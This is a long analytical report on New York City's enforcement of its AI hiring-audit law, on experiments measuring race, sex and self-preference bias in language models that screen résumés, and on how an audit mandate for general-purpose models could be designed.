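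The 17 violations could be spread over 17 companies or concentrated in five or six, so we can't conclude that more than half of the 32 companies may have broken the law.

The results differed partly because the Department's staff skipped their own procedures. The Department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement to get expert help from the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper, it used neither when deciding whether companies had violated the law. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the gap between the two counts points to weaknesses in the Department's criteria, which may not have covered everything the law requires.

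Vilda Vera Mayuga, the Department's commissioner at the time, had offered a different explanation a few days before the review period ended. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she told a City Council committee that the Department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. This is a fair explanation for why the Department would find it hard to judge whether a complicated product counts as a covered tool. It is a less convincing explanation for difficulty in checking the published summaries, because seeing whether a web page gives an audit's date and the source of its data takes no knowledge of machine learning.

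The state's reviewers may also have been too strict. A figure that seems to be missing may be on another page of the employer's website, and an auditor's independence can depend on contracts the public never sees. To confirm any of the 17 possible violations, someone would have to ask the employer about the finding and hear its answer.

Still, the count of 17 possible violations doesn't look inflated. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the required date on which the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits they collected. If the same share of the 32 companies had omitted it, that omission alone would have produced about 27 possible violations. The reviewers may have found the dates elsewhere, or they may not have counted missing dates.

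The comparison shows that the Department's checks missed most of what a second reader thought worth investigating. It can't be used to estimate what share of New York employers comply with the law, because the sample was small and not random, and every company in it had already done more to comply than the many employers with no audit on their websites.

### Why so few people complained

The Department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it received hardly any complaints. A spokesperson told a reporter in September 2024 that it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In June 2025 Mayuga told the Council only that the number was not significant. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports two complaints for the two years of the review.

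That makes it hard to interpret Timko and Schmidt's remark that "many complaints" were unresolved or inadequately reviewed. They may have been counting general inquiries to the call centre, which the reviewers also examined.

The telephone line was one obstacle. RiskTemplate reports that the reviewers made 12 test calls about hiring tools:

| Where 311 sent the caller | Calls |
|---|---|
| The Department, which enforces the law | 3 |
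| The state's Department of Labor | 8 |
| The employer that the caller was complaining about | 1 |

These figures match DLA Piper's statement that 75% of the calls never reached the Department. The city's system also failed to record most of the calls as complaints about automated hiring tools, so a later search of the records would have undercounted the people who had tried to complain. Filing online was little better, because the instructions didn't explain how to file this kind of complaint.

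But misdirected calls can't explain most of the lack of complaints. If real callers fared as badly as the reviewers did, the two recorded complaints would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Twelve calls are too few for a precise estimate, but even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, where about one call in 18 gets through, two complaints would represent only 36 attempts.

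The larger obstacle is that applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that "job-seekers are none the wiser", because they get a rejection or hear nothing and don't know why. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people on its web page to report an employer that used a covered tool without the required audit. But applicants normally learn about a tool from the transparency notice. An employer that ignores the law altogether doesn't send one, so its applicants are the least likely to discover the violation.

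A complaint-based system therefore works best against employers that have partly complied, for example by sending a notice but posting no audit. DiNapoli's office recognised this problem in a newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx reposted as *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025). The Department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

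Relying on complaints works much better for wage laws, which the Department also enforces. A worker who is owed money can compare a payslip with the hours worked, but a rejected applicant has no similar document.

Timko and Schmidt report that the Department never evaluated why complaints were so rare. An evaluation might have shown how much each obstacle mattered. The Department had also done little to publicise the law. Mayuga described roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and messages to community organisations and other agencies, but most of this happened around the time the Department was writing the rules and starting enforcement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's summary, the outreach was not sustained.

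### What the Department accepted and refused

The reviewers made 13 recommendations. The Department agreed to adopt ten in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt's account of its reply covers these measures:

| Measure | The Department's response |
|---|---|
| Publish clear instructions for complaints about hiring tools | Accepted |
| Train staff across divisions and track each complaint from start to finish | Accepted |
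| Consult the city's technology office | Accepted |
| Review published bias audits more rigorously and monitor whether employers renew them each year | Accepted |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in investigations | Accepted |
| Study why so few people complain | Declined |
| Create a process to find possible violations without waiting for complaints | Declined |
| Fully investigate the possible violations that the reviewers found | Declined, though it may review some of them |

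The Department can have rejected only two of the 13 recommendations outright, so the recommendation in the last row is probably the one it accepted in part.

The Department said in its defense that limited resources obliged it to rely mainly on complaints, which is reasonable for an agency with many other laws to enforce. It also said it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. This argument is weak because the Department had little means of detecting non-compliance. It received almost no complaints, and its own check covered only companies that had published an audit. It also declined to study the low number of complaints, which could have helped show whether that number reflected compliance.

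The accepted measures could still catch some violations. Monitoring renewals is probably the easiest, since the Department would need only a list of published audits and their dates. It could start by asking about the 12 reports from 2023 for which Gerchick and colleagues found no later report.

Unfortunately, the combination of accepted and declined measures gives employers who are tempted to hide a covered tool one more reason to do so. An employer that posts an audit can now expect a closer reading of it, while one that posts nothing attracts attention only if somebody complains, which almost nobody does.

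The reviewers had suggested looking for such employers by following up federal discrimination cases and FTC complaints that mention hiring software. The federal cases are now a less useful source because the EEOC has retreated from disparate-impact cases. The Department could look for leads elsewhere, such as in vendors' advertising, which often names their customers, and in job advertisements, which sometimes mention an automated assessment.

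Some guides for employers exaggerate what the review achieved. The Department declined to create a process for finding violations proactively, yet RiskTemplate writes that the recommendations "are pushing DCWP toward proactive enforcement", and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* describes a new phase with more investigations and real penalties. Companies that sell compliance services have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent.

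### Enforcement under Sam Levine

Soon after the review, at the start of 2026, Sam Levine became the Department's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had run consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration. WilmerHale describes an early focus under Levine on pricing, subscriptions, workers' rights and algorithmic decision-making, and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine gave a speech in the autumn setting out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144.

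The new administration has shown that it can win large cases. On 22 September 2026 the city announced a settlement with the delivery company DoorDash (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). The Department's new research division, which analyses data for investigations, helped recover the money. The division's head, Sam Krinsky, describes plans to use the same kind of analysis to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour laws (Law360, *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). Analysts with these skills could also recalculate impact ratios from an employer's records.

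As of early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began, no fine, settlement or named investigation under Local Law 144 appears to be public. The Department may have unannounced investigations under way, or it may have settled matters with a warning. Timko and Schmidt write that enforcement actions during the review period were rare and that the Department did not follow up to make sure companies had fixed the problems.

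Staffing remains a constraint despite the larger budget. Hearing Hearings, an unofficial record of Council hearings, reports that the Department had filled 425 of its 484 authorised posts. About 40 of its staff were enforcement lawyers, 18 of whom worked on worker protection. The committee chair, a former lawyer, said that the FARE Act, a housing law, might alone need 20 to 25 lawyers. The Department will struggle to spare lawyers for a hiring law that brings in almost no complaints when another law brings in many.

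Two measures that the Department supports would do little for job applicants. The Council has passed a ban on personalised pricing, where sellers use customers' personal data to set prices. The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, introduced on 12 November 2026, would let the Department challenge practices that take unfair advantage of consumers without first completing a lengthy rulemaking. Neither would change which hiring tools Local Law 144 covers, what a bias audit must contain or how large the fines are.

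The Department can investigate more employers under existing law. Its commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale, and its first contact with a company may be a simple request for information. It could ask a sample of large employers which hiring software they use for New York jobs and how much weight they give its scores, then examine the records of those whose answers seem doubtful. If it drew the sample at random, the answers would provide the first reasonable estimate of how many employers the law covers, and therefore of how many comply.

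## Experiments on general-purpose models that screen candidates

Vendors built most of the tools in New York's published audits specifically for hiring. Recruiters also use general-purpose models, especially large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which produce text in response to a prompt, or set of written instructions. A recruiter can paste a job description and a résumé into a language model and ask for a score, without first training the model on the employer's past hires.

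Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. Fourteen named ChatGPT among the tools they discussed. The recruiters used generative AI to define job requirements, screen applicants, write interview rubrics and summarise what candidates said. Surati and colleagues looked for people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the interviews can't show how common these uses are.

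A score or ranking is the kind of "simplified output" that Local Law 144 covers, but a prose summary probably isn't, even if the recruiter reads nothing else. An employer that uses ChatGPT directly has no hiring vendor to arrange an audit or pool its records with other customers' records.

### Changing only the name

Researchers have mostly tested language models with correspondence experiments, which economists have long used to test human employers. The researchers make copies of a résumé that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex, then compare the model's decisions. A New York bias audit instead compares different people, those who applied from each group.

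Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 résumés twice, once under a name typical of White Americans and once under a name typical of Black Americans:

| Does the model advance the résumé? | Résumés |
|---|---|
| Under both names | 40 |
| Only under the White name | 8 |
| Only under the Black name | 4 |
| Under neither name | 48 |

The model advances 48% of the résumés with White names and 44% with Black names, a gap of four percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.92. The qualifications are identical, so a difference in the outcome must come from the name or from random variation in the model's output. McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be luck, using only the résumés with different outcomes:

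χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is 8 and c is 4, so the result is 0.75, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 résumés and the same proportions, b would be 80 and c would be 40, and the result would be 12.7. A researcher can easily get the larger sample by generating more résumés, but an auditor has data only on the people who applied.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

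In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this experiment on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They invented 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names and men. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues tested 12 of the later models for differences by sex, and ten favoured women. These are the results for five of the models, with impact ratios that follow from the published rates:

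| Model | Gap by race | Impact ratio | Gap by sex | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points, favouring White names | 0.98 | 1.9 points, favouring men | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Not significant | 0.99 | 5.8 points, favouring women | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.0 points, favouring Black names | 0.93 | 0.8 points, favouring women | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | 1.00 | Not significant | 1.00 |
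| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 1.6 points, favouring Black names | 0.98 | 0.7 points, favouring women | 0.99 |

Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule easily. Claude 3 Haiku fails it for men because it advanced only a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.8 points was large relative to that rate. If it had advanced 91% of applicants, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, the same gap would have given a ratio of 0.94.

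The same arithmetic undermines one of the study's comparisons with human employers. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap by race was larger than the 1.6 points they cite from the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. But employers call back far fewer people than GPT-3.5-turbo did. In an older experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, which the study also cites, a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for White names, while GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.1 points meant only about 2% more.

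Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini answered differently for the two names in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of them. The White name did better in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of them may have been random, because models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to prevent this. The rest would be arbitrary decisions that don't show up in group averages.

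Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of bias reversed because of post-training, the later stage of development in which companies adjust how a model behaves. This is plausible, but their evidence that an earlier generation favoured White men comes from a single model. It is also hard to explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the test by race and 45% in the test by sex, although the prompt was the same.

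### Adding a real company to the prompt

That experiment used short applicant profiles, and its prompt included little about the employer beyond its name and location. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested prompts closer to those an employer might use. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and told the models not to discriminate, using four wordings of that instruction.

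With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Any gap by sex favoured women.

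The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering made the gaps disappear, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer with few vacancies might add that instruction without knowing it could affect fairness.

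Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's written reasoning mentioned race or sex, and it contained only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting each person.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for text about Black and White people, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" associated with race. They did the same for sex. While the model read a résumé, they then adjusted its numbers:

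v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers at one point in its processing, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment gives every applicant the same value along that direction and changes nothing else. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

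This requires access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could try it only on open models. An employer that rents a commercial model would need the developer to do it. The experiments also left out detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with White applicants and men with women. Marks works for Anthropic, which developed one of the commercial models.

### Both methods on the same applicants

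Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used both impact ratios and a correspondence experiment in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). They used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The preprint, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), describes 801 applicants who had submitted a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. GPT-3.5 summarised each application and rated the applicant from 1 to 5.

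The researchers first calculated impact ratios, as a New York auditor would, and found that the result depended on the cut-off. If the district advanced only people rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants advanced at higher rates than White applicants. If it also advanced those rated 4, White applicants had the higher rate, and if it advanced everyone rated 3 or above, the rates were nearly equal. The sample was too small to estimate these ratios precisely. In the supplement to the published study, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the calculation for 11 models and found that almost all could fail the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

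The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the name, title, pronouns and college, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as mention of a husband. They also asked the models to identify each applicant's race and sex, which confirmed that the changes usually worked. The models rated women and non-White applicants slightly higher. The differences in hiring rates were only a few percentage points and largest at the highest cut-off.

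The low impact ratios therefore can't be taken as the size of the models' bias, because some of the gap between groups may come from real differences between the applicants, or from chance. The two methods can give very different results. If 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group X and 40 in group Y have the required licence, a tool that advances everyone with a licence and no one else has an impact ratio of 0.67 for group Y, but changing the applicants' names doesn't change its decisions.

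Now suppose the tool also advances a third of the unlicensed applicants with names typical of group Y. This adds 20 people, so 60 advance from each group and the impact ratio is 1.0. A New York audit would show parity even though the tool favors some applicants because of their names. A correspondence experiment would detect that advantage.

Correspondence experiments have a different limitation. If a vendor deletes names before the model reads the résumés, changing the names can't affect the result, but the model may still respond to other signs of race or sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar details from the Texas applications, and the impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from what remained, such as their past jobs and ways of speaking, almost as well as from the full applications.

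Barach proposes that a single audit report both the ratio and the decisions that protected characteristics changed. In his test on census data, correcting those decisions raised the ratio, but not to legal parity, because supposedly neutral qualifications were also correlated with the protected characteristics.

### Why the experiments disagree

In an earlier simulation, by contrast, some systems discriminated significantly by race and sex, especially against Black men. Wilson and Caliskan published the original study in 2024 and describe it in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025).

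They had used language models to convert each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranked the résumés by how closely their numbers matched the job's, rather than asking a chatbot for a decision. In a later paper, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) repeated this procedure with three such models and took the top 10% of résumés. When they compared White men with Black, Asian or Hispanic men, White men's average share of the top résumés ranged from 61% to 84%.

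An embedding model measures how similar two texts are, so post-training that affects a chatbot's answers about applicants may have little bearing on it. The signals of race were also stronger, because Wilson and colleagues changed names and also added student organisations that stated the race of Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants but not of White ones. This was a sensible way to make race clear, but some of the gap may come from the extra words making a résumé less similar to the job description.

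Chatbots' results also depend on how a researcher signals race. In one test by Karvonen and Marks, the résumés had no names but mentioned a college alumni group. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this comparison isolates race less well than one based on names. But adjusting the direction that represents race inside the open models reduced the gap, which suggests that race at least partly explains it.

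Experiments on models with the same name can disagree. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minority applicants. Gao's team dates its version to May 2023 and asked for one word about applicants for entry-level jobs at large companies. In the published study, Gaebler's team used a version from January 2024 and asked for a written assessment and a rating of prospective teachers. Because the version, the prompt and the job all differed, these two studies cannot show which difference reversed the result.

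Studies also differ on how much the prompt matters. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt, told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern hardly changed. Karvonen and Marks found large changes when they added company details or demanded greater selectivity. A prompt may therefore be robust to the variations an auditor tries and still fail when an employer adds something else.

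Ranking can also change results because a candidate's position can depend on who else is on the list. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, studied the attraction effect, in which adding a third option changes people's choice between the first two. For example, a recruiter torn between an experienced applicant and a better-educated one may lean towards the first after seeing a third applicant who has the same education as the first but slightly less experience. This effect can't occur when a model scores each résumé separately, so the same model could treat a group differently when it ranks people than when it scores them.

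### Preferring a model's own writing

Some unfairness doesn't follow demographic lines. Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model that screens résumés favours text it wrote itself. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Each of several models wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, then chose between its version and the original.

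Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions. The researchers measured the bias as the probability of choosing the model's version minus the probability of choosing the person's, after accounting for writing quality. It ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. A bias of 82% means the model chose its own version 91% of the time and the human version 9%.

Writing quality is hard to define, so it is hard to rule out as an explanation for the preference. Xu and colleagues controlled for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, and had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs. The models may still have been responding to a real difference in quality that these checks missed. But the preference sometimes depended on which other model had written the text. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to LLaMA 3.3-70B's by 69 points and to GPT-4o's by 28.

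In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Real effects are probably smaller, because the main experiment showed the models only the résumé summaries, while a real screener would also see work history and education. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

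A New York audit would detect this only if some groups used the favoured model more than others. Even then, the impact ratio would show a gap by sex or race but give no sign that writing software had caused it.

### People who decide with a model's advice

Employers sometimes argue that the law doesn't cover their tool because a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested how much a biased tool influences that person. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

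Two of the applicants were White men and two were equally qualified men from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard decisions by people who weren't paying attention. The researchers supplied the advice, labelled it as an AI's, and controlled how biased it was. In the moderate condition, they used either a bias based on their tests of the three embedding models or the reverse of that bias.

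Participants had to choose three of the four qualified applicants, so they always favoured one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| AI advice | Participants who favoured White applicants | Impact ratio of the group chosen less often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 75% | 0.71 |
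| Recommended only White applicants | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 0.71 |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 0.57 |

The impact ratios can be calculated from the percentages, because a participant who favoured White applicants chose both of them and one of the other two, giving selection rates of 100% for White applicants and 50% for the others. Participants as a whole treated the groups almost equally without advice, but their choices would have failed the four-fifths rule when the advice was moderately biased. Results for low-paid jobs were similar, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

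Distrusting the advice didn't fully protect people from it. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who considered the advice poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White applicants than without advice. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points towards applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

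The experiment probably overstates the influence of advice on ordinary hiring decisions. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI's advice. A recruiter who knows the job well might overrule the AI when one applicant is clearly better. The participants also had no stake in the outcome. But real recruiters often have less than a minute per résumé, and many applicants for the same job are hard to tell apart.

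These results suggest that human review alone does not prove that a tool has little influence. A recruiter can believe that the tool's score counts for no more than other criteria and still follow it in most close cases. An employer could test for this influence by hiding the score from some recruiters at random and comparing their choices with those of recruiters who saw it.

In interviews, Surati and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and practice. Recruiters insisted that they had the final say, but they often decided using criteria, rubrics and summaries that AI had written. If a summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the recruiter may reject that person even though no score or recommendation influenced the decision. Recruiters, particularly those early in their careers, also reported losing skills they need to notice such mistakes.

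Some of the researchers behind the experiment argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that requiring a human in the process is not enough, because people can't reliably identify and correct a model's bias. Under New York's law, involving a human can even remove the requirement to check for bias.

### New York audits of language models

At least two published Local Law 144 audits cover tools built on language models: the 2026 audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer and an audit of Gem's AI Ranking. BABL AI completed the Gem audit on 12 November 2024, and the software company Okta posted it. Gem's tool uses a language model to score each résumé from 0 to 100% against criteria the recruiter writes. BABL AI concluded that the bias testing met its own audit criteria.

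The audit of AI Ranking uses a single median for all scores, although different recruiters wrote the criteria behind them. One recruiter might ask for five years of experience with a programming language and another for "leadership potential", and the model could treat applicants fairly under the first criterion but not the second. The experiments by Karvonen and Marks give good reason to expect such differences.

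Ashby's Criteria Evaluation model, which may not be a language model, also uses résumés to decide whether an applicant meets each criterion that the user sets. Recruiters review these decisions separately. In *Bias evaluation for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation model* (2024), FairNow reported no evidence of disparate impact.

The Eightfold audit combines the two methods, although this is not stated. Its ratios by sex come from real interviews, but its ratios by race come from simulated candidates who differ only by name, which makes the race analysis closer to a correspondence experiment.

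## What an audit mandate for general-purpose models would have to specify

The published audits of Gem's and Eightfold's products treat a language model and the software around it as one tool, but several companies may decide how such a tool behaves. A developer trains the model, a vendor builds a product on it and writes its standing instructions, and each employer adds its own criteria and decides how many applicants to advance. An audit law has to divide the work of auditing among these companies and specify when a change by one of them makes the last audit outdated.

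### Who must act and what the auditor tests

New York's law puts every duty on the employer. An employer can rewrite its hiring criteria, but it can't stop a developer from changing the model and may not hear about the change. The developer has no records of who applied for the job and can't foresee every prompt. A hiring-software vendor usually knows the product best, but no such vendor is involved when a recruiter pastes résumés into ChatGPT.

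Whom the law should bind depends partly on what the auditor has to test:

| What the auditor tests | What the test can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Weaknesses that many products may share | The effects of the vendor's instructions and the employer's criteria |
| The vendor's product | Bias under the standard instructions and typical criteria | The effects of one employer's unusual criteria or cut-off |
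| One employer's use | Outcomes for real applicants at the real cut-off | Gaps too small to measure among that employer's applicants |

Testing the model alone would be cheapest, because one test could serve thousands of employers. But it could easily miss bias that appears only when the prompt describes a real company, as in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

A sensible law would split the duties. The vendor would have its product tested with the kinds of prompts its customers write, and the employer would report outcomes for its own applicants. The developer would announce changes to the model in advance and let auditors query it. Groves and colleagues likewise want future laws to recognise "distributed responsibility", perhaps by placing audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms. An employer that used a chatbot directly would have to arrange the vendor's tests itself, and might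 therefore buy a tested product instead.

### Which uses count

New York's test depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's output, so it works badly for a model that influences hiring without producing a score. If a recruiter reads a model's summary of an applicant, for example, nobody could say how much weight the recruiter gave it.

A law could instead cover any output about a particular applicant that someone consults before deciding whether the applicant advances. This would include scores, rankings and summaries, but not help with job advertisements or scheduling. A rubric written by a model is a borderline case, because it affects every applicant without being about any particular one. A manager could have written the same rubric, so ordinary discrimination law may deal with it better than an audit would.

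Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions include a presumption about when a system has materially influenced a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the state should narrow the presumption to match the statute. Such a presumption has a clear advantage over New York's approach because it can leave it to the employer, which has the records, to show that a tool made little difference.

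Summaries have no selection rate, so a mandate that covered them would need a different test. An auditor could change only the name on a résumé, have the model summarise both versions, and count how often a qualification appears in one summary but not the other.

### One screener, two employers and a new model

Suppose a vendor sells a résumé screener built on another company's model. Employer A asks the screener to look for experience with a particular programming language and advances the top 10% of applicants. Employer B asks for leadership potential and advances the top half. An auditor examines both employers' records in January. In July the developer replaces the model, and neither employer changes anything.

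Here are invented results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women at each employer, before and after the update:

| Employer | Model | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 102 | 98 | 0.96 |
| B | Old | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Both combined | Old | 622 | 578 | 0.93 |
| A | New | 120 | 80 | 0.67 |
| B | New | 505 | 495 | 0.98 |
| Both combined | New | 625 | 575 | 0.92 |

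The update made the tool much worse for women at employer A and slightly better for them at employer B. The combined ratio hardly changed, so even a new audit could miss the problem if it pooled the two employers' records.

New York's rules set a yearly deadline but don't say when an updated tool becomes a new one. Both employers could probably keep citing the January audit until the following January. As evidence, however, the audit covers only the decisions they made before July. Other changes would leave more of it intact:

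| Change after the audit | What the audit still covers | What the auditor has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| One employer moves its cut-off | All the scores | Recalculate that employer's ratios from the stored scores |
| One employer rewrites its prompt | The other employer's results | Score that employer's applications again |
| The vendor rewrites its standing instructions | Decisions made before the change | Score a sample from every employer again |
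| The developer updates the model | Decisions made before the update | Score a sample from every employer again |
| A third employer joins with its own prompt | The first two employers' results | Test the new prompt, then audit the new employer's outcomes |

After an update, the auditor could run the stored applications through the old and new models with the same prompts and cut-offs, without waiting for new applicants. Because the applicants are the same, any change in the ratio must come from the model or from random variation in its answers. Running each version several times would help to tell these apart. In the example, this comparison would have revealed the ratio of 0.67 before employer A rejected anyone with the new model.

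The law would still have to specify which updates require a full audit. Cen and Alur note that the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it is hard to tell from a developer's description whether a modification is substantial. A law could instead define a substantial modification by its results, for example as an update that changes the outcome for more than 5% of stored applications. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and a smaller change could still mostly affect one group, so the short test should also report the changes for each group.

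Requiring a full audit after every update might do harm, because newer models are sometimes less biased and a vendor facing an expensive audit might put off switching to one. A short test at each update and a full audit once a year would reduce that risk. The developer would have to keep the old version available for a while after releasing the new one so that auditors could compare them.

### Records, tests and filing

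New York's audits start from historical data, which may not exist in usable form for a general-purpose model. The scores might be only in a recruiter's chat history, and the applicants' race and sex only in the human resources department's records.

An audit mandate would therefore have to start with record-keeping. For each applicant, the employer or vendor would store the prompt, the model version, the output and the eventual decision, along with any demographic details the applicant chose to give. Employers could keep these details separate from the recruiters' files and join the two only for the audit.

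New York's impact ratios would still be needed, but a law for language models should add a correspondence test using the employer's own prompt. The approximate number of résumé pairs needed is:

pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs with different outcomes ÷ gap²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If changing the name altered 7% of answers, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini, and the audit had to detect a gap of two percentage points, the auditor would need 7.85 × 0.07 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,400 pairs. To detect the same gap by comparing different people, as New York's audits do, an auditor would need almost 10,000 applicants in each group if the tool advanced about half of them.

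New York has employers post audit results on their own websites. A central file would be far more useful if several products use the same model, provided that every entry named the model and its version. When an auditor found a fault in one version, the regulator could look up every employer that relied on it and warn them. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested that vendors publish the audits of all the employers using their tools, which would provide some of the same information.

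### What a bad result should trigger

New York's audit law requires no action after a bad result. A stricter law could require an investigation when a ratio falls below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation, or when changing a candidate's name produces a significant gap. An automatic ban would go too far, since the tool might be measuring something the job requires.

The investigation should also establish who has to fix the problem. In the example, the auditor would run employer A's applications through both the old and new models, trying A's and B's prompts with each. If the ratio were low only with the new model and A's prompt, A could rewrite its prompt or the vendor could return to the old model. If it were low with the new model under both prompts, the vendor would probably have to change its instructions or find another model, and the developer should hear about the fault.

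The employer would then have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to correct or justify the problem, and would have to stop using the tool if it did neither. An employer that stopped a model from responding to names could also answer the federal objection to changing a hiring method for the sake of racial balance, because it would be treating identical applications alike.

### What Mobley v. Workday has decided

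The main case on whether a vendor is liable for biased hiring software began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that companies using Workday's screening tools had rejected more than 100 of his applications. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case. She let most of the amended case proceed that July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law counts an employer's agents as employers, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates.

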